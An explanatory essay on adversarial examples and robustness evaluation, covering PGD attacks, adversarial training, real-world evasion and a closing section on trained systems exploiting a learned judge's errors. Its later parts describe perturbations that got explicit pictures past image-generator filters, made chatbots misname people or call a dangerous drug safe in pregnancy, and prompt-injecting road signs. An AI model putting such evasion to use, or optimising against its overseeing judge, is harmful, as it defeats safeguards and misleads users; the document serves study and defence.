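# Adversarial robustness of deep networks: why it matters for safety and whether the reported progress is real

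## What is adversarial robustness, and how is it measured?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "cat". Nearly all of these are deep neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. The networks do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker who can adjust the pixels can usually produce a picture that looks the same to a person and that the network mislabels, often with high confidence. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. In his talk *Some Lessons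 from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading model labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change, the model labelled it "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

The problem is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. A linear filter multiplies each feature of an email by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Spammers used similar tricks, misspelling words that triggered filters and adding words typical of legitimate mail.

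Biggio, Corona and colleagues turned these tricks into a general procedure in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). Many classifiers compute a continuous score before they give a label, and an attacker can use the gradient of that score to see how much changing each feature of the input would raise or lower it. The attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that makes it look more innocent to the classifier, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. If a step takes the input further from the original than a set limit, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

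Biggio and colleagues tried this on detectors that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who could not see inside the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 samples labelled by the real detector, then attacking the substitute. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but this was due to a weakness in the attack. The networks' scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the malicious file towards known legitimate ones, the attack could make progress again.

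Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same vulnerability in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network assign it a given wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. On pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read but still left the classifier right 51% of the time.

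### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness is well defined only if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no restrictions could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of something else.

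An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the attacker usually cares about only one kind of error, a malicious program classified as harmless.

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and how any defence works, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs or works from a substitute model. Biggio and Roli add grey-box cases in between and point out that even a black-box attacker knows a good deal. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. Academic evaluations mostly assume the white-box case. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small,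 easily replaced secret such as a key. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker under the same limits, but the reverse does not hold.

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still use gradients by building an adversarial example on a substitute model and submitting it to the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it is possible because adversarial examples often work on models other than the one they were built against. Szegedy and colleagues saw this between networks of different sizes and between networks that shared no training data. In one of their tests, examples built against a digit classifier with two layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3% of inputs in a classifier with two layers of 100, while somewhat larger random noise caused none. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the idea to transfer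 between different learning techniques and to attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), cites a large study by Liu and colleagues in which untargeted examples transferred easily but targeted ones rarely produced the intended label on the new model. This distinction disappears for a detector with only two labels, because any error produces the other label.

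That leaves the changes themselves. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, ε, and measure the size of a change δ in one of two ways:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value in the picture up or down by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the square root. A budget of 0.5 on a small colour picture lets the attacker change one value by half the brightness range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each.

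Most published results use one of three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as "ship" and "frog". CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size, in a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended models, sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. It sets the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for the CIFAR sets. Researchers choose budgets small enough that no permitted change should alter the true label.

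Few people think real attackers keep their changes within an ℓ∞ budget. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited, but defend them because they are precise enough to test and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

### Robust accuracy

With the threat model fixed, the measure follows. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which every permitted change leaves the label correct. For a classifier f and n test pictures xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, under an ℓ∞ budget:

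$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because each picture's term is the minimum over all permitted δ, a single change that causes an error sets it to 0. The unaltered picture counts as a permitted change (δ = 0), so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Some papers instead report the average size of the smallest change that causes an error, which avoids picking one budget but depends on finding that smallest change.

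### Why the worst change is so much worse than a random one

A linear classifier for pictures the size of those in CIFAR-10 shows how the minimum in that formula can differ sharply from an average. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier has 3,072 weights, and in this example each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The classifier answers "cat" if the weighted sum of the values is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The attacker can change each value by up to 8/255 and wants to change the answer from "cat" to "dog".

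The best plan is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, always by the full 8/255. Each change then moves the total in the same direction, and the shift is

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now suppose that a coin toss decides, for each value separately, whether it goes up or down by 8/255. Most of the changes cancel out. A sum of n independent terms of equal size and random sign has a typical magnitude of √n times one term, so the typical shift is

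$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The two altered pictures are equally far from the original by either norm, but the chosen change is about 55 times as effective as the random one. A cat picture with a score of 0.5 will still be classified correctly after any practical number of random changes of this size, but the attacker can get it misclassified on the first try. The chance that the coin tosses produce exactly the worst change is about one in 10⁹²⁵.

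Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalized the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the output by up to εmn, so the possible shift grows with the number of pixels even if the change to each pixel stays the same size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that, in a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, robustness to random noise was at least 15 times as large as robustness to adversarial changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then proved that this factor is on the order of √d for d dimensions, even for non-linear classifiers, provided the boundary between classes does not curve too much. Their estimates matched measurements on deep networks well. They also showed that, in the linear case, an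 attacker confined to a randomly chosen subspace with 1% of the dimensions can succeed with a change only about ten times as long as the shortest possible one, which may still be hard to see in a detailed image.

Testing with random noise measures a model's average behaviour, which can be excellent even when its worst case is terrible. Carlini and colleagues make the same point with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

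The arithmetic is sound for linear models, but it may not explain why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues believed it did, because networks are designed to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks that divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. It found that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, whereas the linear explanation predicts that they share one. It also found significantly more non-linearity along a line in the attack direction than along a line in a random direction. These results are strong evidence against the simple version of the linear explanation. Theoretical work continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the claim in its title for the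 type of network most common in image recognition. The definition of robust accuracy does not depend on which explanation is correct.

### Projected gradient descent

Against the linear classifier, the attacker can calculate the worst change directly from the weights. In a deep network, the effect of each pixel depends on all the others, so the attacker has to search. The search uses the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to increase it.

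The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, tries to increase the loss in one step. It shifts every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient for that pixel. With an ε of 0.25, it raised one network's error rate on handwritten digits from under 2% to 89.4%. FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget for a two-class linear model, but it may miss it for a deep network because the gradient at the starting point may not predict the loss further away.

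Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many small steps and checks the gradient again at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where L is the loss, θ the weights, y the true label and α the step size. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which returns the picture to the permitted range.

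For example, a pixel value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can range from 112 to 128 if the budget is 8. The attack starts at a random point in that range, perhaps 125. If the gradient is positive, meaning that a higher value raises the loss, a step of size 2 moves the value to 127. If the gradient is still positive, the next step moves it to 129, which is out of range, so the projection sets it back to 128. The attack changes all the other values in the picture at the same time, and a change in any of them can reverse the gradient for this one. Evaluators often run the whole search several times from different random starts and count the picture as broken if any run succeeds.

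### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues set it out as a minimisation over weights of a maximised loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the average loss low even under those changes. The training procedure takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each with the weights held fixed, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels. Because adversarial examples are computed against the current weights, PGD has to be run again for the next batch. With seven PGD steps, each update takes roughly eight gradient computations instead of one.

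Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that this alternation moves the weights in a useful direction if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, and PGD runs from 100,000 random starts around the same picture ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD is close to the strongest attack possible using gradients alone, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

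Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. They also found that robustness requires enough network capacity, as small networks trained on PGD examples sometimes learned nothing and gave every picture the same label.

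Their results for one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, are worth reading row by row:

| Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The defense lowered clean accuracy; a network of the wider design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. But the gain in robustness was real, because 45.8% under a serious attack was far better than undefended networks managed. The transfer attacks in the last two rows were weaker than the white-box attacks, and the weakest barely lowered accuracy. Every row tests the same network, which is the most important point for measurement. Someone who stopped at FGSM would have reported a robust accuracy of 56.1%, and someone who tried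 only examples from an undefended copy would have reported 86.0%.

### A failed attack proves nothing

The formula for robust accuracy takes a minimum over every permitted change. Evaluators cannot try them all, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Evaluators instead run an attack, which proposes one change for each picture, and count the pictures that the network still labels correctly.

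That count can err in only one direction. If the proposed change causes an error, the picture is not robust, and no further test can alter that. If the label stays correct, there are two possibilities: either no permitted change would work, or one would and the attack missed it. The attack may have taken too few steps or steps of the wrong size, or the defence may have made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. The count therefore includes every picture that is truly robust, plus every picture on which the attack fell short:

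$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy}$$

Adding more attacks, and counting a picture as robust only if it survives all of them, can lower the measured robust accuracy towards the true figure. The result is still an upper bound, even with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and colleagues use for their leaderboard. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the label, which certified defences provide. The proven figure is often far below the accuracy measured under the best attacks.

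Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe accuracy under a given attack as a workable proxy for the true risk, but warn that a model can improve on the proxy alone, which widens the gap between measured and true robustness. When they attacked several recently published defences with methods that do not need gradients, accuracy fell to near zero. A published robust accuracy of 60% is therefore an upper bound, and we cannot tell from it how much lower the true figure may be.

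## Do adversarial examples threaten systems that are in use?

Adversarial examples are a practical threat only when someone gains from the error, has enough access to cause it, and has no easier way to get the same result. Researchers can break a classifier on test images without showing that anyone would have a reason to do so. Spammers meet the first two conditions, since they gain when a message reaches the inbox and can send as many test messages as they like. But they have no reason to compute gradients if misspelling a word works just as well. Most of the disagreement about practical risk is over whether attackers have an easier method.

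### Attackers who need not keep their changes small

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the same game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly, within a budget under some norm. The five researchers, who included Ian Goodfellow, asked which real attackers face such rules. They sorted attackers by what the altered input still has to achieve:

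- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker starts from a given picture, and nobody may be able to tell the new version from the old.
- **Preserved content.** Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to keep the match watchable, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with heavy cropping or a thick border.
- **Unsuspicious input.** A banned visitor can wear any disguise that looks like an ordinary face to the guards.
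- **Required payload.** Spam has to carry its advertisement and malware has to run, but the attacker can build either from scratch.
- **No constraint.** A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything at all up to its face scanner.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" identifies real or plausible attackers for every kind of limit on what an attacker may change, except the requirement that the change be indistinguishable. An attacker may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover, but can usually fall back on an obvious one. Crude methods also tend to defeat human reviewers. A driver might design a licence plate that a traffic camera misreads, but anyone fined by mistake can contest the ticket, and a person will then look at the photograph. Sellers already offer a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate in any photograph,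 so that a person can't read it either.

An attacker who can choose the input freely may not need to change anything. Every classifier mislabels some ordinary pictures, so the attacker can submit pictures until it mislabels one. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered pictures make this easier. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the previous section mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered pictures, against 4.8% for a similar network with ordinary training. Gilmer and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained digit classifier that other researchers had failed to break while keeping their changes within the size limit it was trained for. When the attack could repaint the background but not the digit, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Passing the small-change test therefore may be necessary for security but is not sufficient.

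The paper notes that Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point. He thought that the number of errors mattered less to an attacker than whether the errors were easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Gradient attacks are dangerous by that standard, since a single step is very likely to find an error in most undefended models. This seems to me to describe the weakness correctly, but it doesn't identify a real attacker who would exploit it.

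### What real attackers do

Four years later, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for such attackers in a security company's records. The company sold a detector that used several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a known brand's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these before they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The detector had marked the rest as uncertain for other reasons, such as a new logo.

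Attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, often several at once. They restyled the company name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company name on 16. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that, without asking the attackers, they cannot be certain how these pages were made. Their sample also includes only pages that left the detector unsure, so the analysts would never have seen an attack that made it confidently accept a phishing page. I still find the study convincing on its main point, because attackers had little reason to use better methods.

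But the title can mislead, because a phishing page with a blurred logo is an adversarial example whether or not its maker computed a gradient. The study therefore shows attackers evading a commercial classifier, with some success, by methods that most academic papers do not test. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker who cannot compute gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best.

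Attackers can find it harder to get access to a deployed system than black-box experiments suggest. Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe from the inside, has four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the last classifies the content. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and the first layer cuts off the rapid queries that many black-box attacks need. Network intrusion detection systems are even less promising targets for gradient attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally cannot query these systems, and repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade one.

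Skilled people can beat classifiers they can query, though. In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors accepted them all, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Four teams succeeded completely. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but spent 42 days. Another entrant, working alone, finished in 12 days with 608 queries. Research papers often measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of queries, which leaves out the labour and expertise a criminal would have to pay for.

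### When is a robust model worth its price?

Even if attacks do occur, a defence can cost more than it saves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), give a simple model of the choice. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack defeats the ordinary model, that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then make equally many errors when

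$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1-A+z, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad z = Ap.$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate on normal inputs, 1% of inputs are attacks, and every attack fools it, its overall accuracy is 94.05%. A robust model has to at least match that to be worth using, even before counting the cost of training it.

The assumption about robust models is generous, because the CIFAR-10 network in the previous section kept only 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack in the table. If R is robust accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the loss in clean accuracy, the break-even condition becomes pR = (1 − p)z. With R = 45.8% and z = 7.9 points, attacks would have to make up about 15% of all inputs before adversarial training reduced the total number of errors. The true figure would be higher, because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.

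The answer depends heavily on the assumption that all errors do equal harm. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share in the same example falls from 15% to about 0.17%, or one input in 580. Raff and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loan approved in error. An honest borrower may return the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it where the law can't recover it.

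They conclude that most companies should first try cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of its decisions by hand. They consider white-box evasion impractical, since anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to do damage. But they rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic, and consider a robust model an important defence against both. They say these ratings are their own judgement. Even so, they make one of the strongest recent arguments against investing in robustness, and they accept that some systems need it.

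### Signs, stripes and cameras

In the most famous physical attack, published in 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that an image classifier mistook it for a different road sign. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, and the stickers were easy to see. Gilmer and colleagues objected that an attacker who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning. A car also has to cope with signs that the wind has blown over. The experiment showed that an attack can still work after printing and from different viewpoints, but it is weak evidence that anyone could crash a car this way.

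More recent work tests a larger part of the driving system. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described attacks on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. The software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. Nearby points shift more than distant ones:

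$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{gap between the cameras}}{\text{shift}}$$

When a pattern repeats, several matches look equally good. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are half a metre apart, and a striped panel is 10 metres away. The correct shift between the two images is 50 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour and get a shift of 60 or 40 pixels, so it calculates the panel's distance as 8.3 or 12.5 metres.

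Researchers in Florida, led by Sara Rampazzi and working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made the perception system of the car behind underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and sometimes a small pattern in the right place was enough to cause the error.

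These tests were run in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The university's announcement gives no success rates and reports no accident in traffic, and the team will present the full study in November. Rampazzi also stresses that striped fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. This makes the finding more important for safety, since the error can occur without the first two conditions for an attack. It also means the fault lies partly in how stereo vision works, and the team's proposed defences change the depth calculation instead of adding training examples.

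Other depth attacks require more preparation. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that covers an object and makes it blend into the background in the computed depth. The paper tests the texture in simulation and on real stereo pictures, and reports that it caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full set of driving software. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), scratches on a camera lens produced streaks of light that shifted the estimated distance of an approaching vehicle, by day and by night. A second, undamaged camera did not prevent the error, and neither did adversarial training once the researchers had redesigned the attack for the newly trained model. However, the attacker needs physical access to the camera, which would also allow cruder damage.

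People have a clearer motive to evade surveillance. The American company Flock Safety runs roadside cameras that record a car's make, colour and distinguishing marks as well as its plate. The security researcher Bill Swearingen designs patterns for clothing and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance algorithms, according to *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026). The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports in *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* that Swearingen drove a patterned Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera and said the system did not register a vehicle.

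Someone who wants to avoid tracking benefits from this error and needs access only to their own car. The pattern can be conspicuous if they do not mind attracting attention. But the evidence is limited. Centrum.cz reports only one public test, on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. Swearingen's project says it has tested patterns on eleven vision models in commercial use and found none that reliably fools them all. He keeps the strongest patterns secret so that camera operators cannot retrain their models on them. Patterned clothes are already on sale, but buyers have no good way to check whether they work on a particular camera.

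Some altered road signs instead display written commands that a driving model follows, an attack called prompt injection. MotorBox cautions in *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma* that tests of this attack do not show that cars now on sale are vulnerable.

### When people trust the model's account of a picture

Gilmer and colleagues looked for an attacker who needed an unnoticeable change and did not find one, though they allowed that one might still turn up. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) believe they have found one. People now ask vision-language models, chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, whether a news photograph is real or which of two products to buy, and they assume that the answer is about the picture they see. If an attacker has altered the picture so that the model responds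 to different content, users get a confident answer that doesn't match what they see. They have no obvious reason to doubt it unless the tampering is visible, so the attacker needs a change that goes unnoticed.

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the picture and, in some cases, the question, but knows nothing about the target model's weights or design. The attack succeeds only if the model's answer serves the attacker's purpose and a person viewing the picture believes it is what it appears to be. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does not help, because the request appears harmless to the model and it follows its rules in answering.

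An attacker who can only alter a picture is limited in what they can make a chatbot say. If someone asks a chatbot that can search current news who died today, no altered picture will make it falsely name a famous person, because no picture makes that an honest answer. But an attacker who also writes the question can ask "who is it?" next to a headline about a death. The chatbot then names the person whose face the alteration imitates, and readers wrongly conclude on their own that this person died.

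The researchers used ordinary PGD on public models to build transfer attacks, a combination that dates from 2016. Most tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested the attacks on six production models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The content-filter tests also included image-generation systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

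The paper's headline range, 22–100%, covers two different tests. In the first, the researchers altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for one of the other nine. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people in pictures. In the second, they altered explicit photographs that all three image generators had refused to turn into cartoons.

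| Test | System | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model names the person the attacker chose (90 pictures) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% |
| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% |
| | Grok 4.2 | 54.4% |
| Generator accepts an explicit picture (100 pictures, two kinds of target) | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 70% and 94% |
| | GPT 5.4 Image 2 | 92% and 96% |
| | Grok-Imagine-Image-Pro | 84% and 100% |

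An attacker who only wants to hide someone's identity has a much easier task. The same four models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases. In another test, on Google's image generator, 86 of 100 altered pictures got past a rule against editing photographs of public figures.

The highest rates do not support the argument about trust, however, because a person evading a content filter wants the forbidden content to stay recognisable and does not mind if people notice some distortion. Gilmer and colleagues had already found this kind of attacker, who has content to preserve, realistic. Better evidence for that argument comes from Zhang and colleagues' other tests. They altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the 1969 moon landing, and asked each model five times whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers,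 Qwen in 47.5%, GPT 5.4 and Llama in 67.5%, Grok in 97.5% and a Gemini model in 100%.

In another test, five of the six models said every time that an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the package. Because models are good at reading the print on a box, the researchers had to raise the budget to 32/255, four times the usual size, which makes the change easier for a person to notice.

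Shopping may be the most plausible use of adversarial examples. All the models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one until the researchers altered the photograph of the cheaper watch, and then they all recommended the cheaper one. A dishonest seller would gain directly from that and already controls the product photograph. A slightly noisy photograph of the real product is also much easier to defend than a picture of a better watch. If the seller posted a picture of a better watch, the buyer would notice when the parcel arrived, and the marketplace would have evidence of fraud.

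These success rates measure only how the models answered. The threat model also requires users to overlook the alteration and believe the answer, and the rates don't establish how often they would. Zhang and colleagues concede that some of their changes are visible at high resolution, and that a long answer can give the attack away, for instance by naming the wrong drug. They also chose the starting pictures and targets by hand to suit what they wanted to demonstrate. On the other hand, a real attacker could test many versions in private and publish only the one that worked, so the rates for single attempts would understate the attacker's chance of success. I think they have answered the objection that nobody needs an unnoticeable change. But they have not shown that anyone has used one to deceive the public, and they describe real-world attacks as something that may yet happen.

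### What harm is on record?

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 public reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The search is old and depends on how people described the incidents, but later reviewers have not found much more. Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks that others had presented as practical or real, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Several were academic demonstrations, and others were weaknesses researchers had reported to a company before any known misuse.

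One of these weaknesses, in antivirus software from Cylance, was serious. The software used a learned detector along with a list of trusted programs to prevent false alarms. Researchers extracted the list, copied pieces of text from it into malicious files, and got the detector to pass them as harmless. This attack closely resembles the old trick of adding innocent words to spam. Because anyone could buy the software and study it, Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in this case.

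None of these reviews documents an injury or financial loss caused by an unnoticeable, gradient-computed change to an image. Cruder evasion routinely causes harm, since spam, phishing and pirated broadcasts all depend on getting past automated filters. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that systems are safe from subtle attacks, because a victim would see only a wrong answer, which these models often give even when no one is attacking them, and would have no reason to report an attack. But it would be a mistake to count every unexplained error as a hidden attack. When researchers in the phishing study looked closely at one set of suspicious cases, they found blurred logos.

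### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses and alter their outputs or performance, even if no harm from such attacks has been recorded. Adversarial examples are among the attacks that providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to. High-risk systems include many of those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people by their faces, as well as safety components in certain regulated products.

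The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Some of the systems in the most recent experiments will remain outside Article 15 even then. The Act leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval legislation, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it about photographs. Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy for the systems it covers. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so what counts as adequate protection will depend on how well those tests work.

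## Why would robustness matter for AI safety beyond ordinary security?

AI safety researchers study how capable AI systems could cause serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Some of these researchers care about adversarial robustness for reasons that have little to do with ordinary security. If one learned model trains or judges another, the training process can act as the attacker. If a model blocks requests for dangerous knowledge, it has to withstand the most determined users. Attacking a system as hard as possible also gives an estimate of how badly it can fail, which is useful even if nobody intends to harm it. These arguments assume that models won't become robust just by becoming more capable, an assumption researchers have tested on Go programs and language models.

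### When training exploits a learned judge

The nonprofit FAR.AI made the argument about learned judges in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It has three premises:

1. Most proposals for aligning an AI system, which means getting it to do what its developers intend, use a second "helper" model to train or check the main one.
2. Helper models have errors that an adversary can find. FAR.AI's best guess is that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every current learned system that does a non-trivial task.
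3. Training pushes the main system towards the helper's errors whenever those errors earn a better score.

If all three hold, the main system can end up doing well by the helper's standard and badly by ours, even if nobody intends it. The "adversary" may just be gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights.

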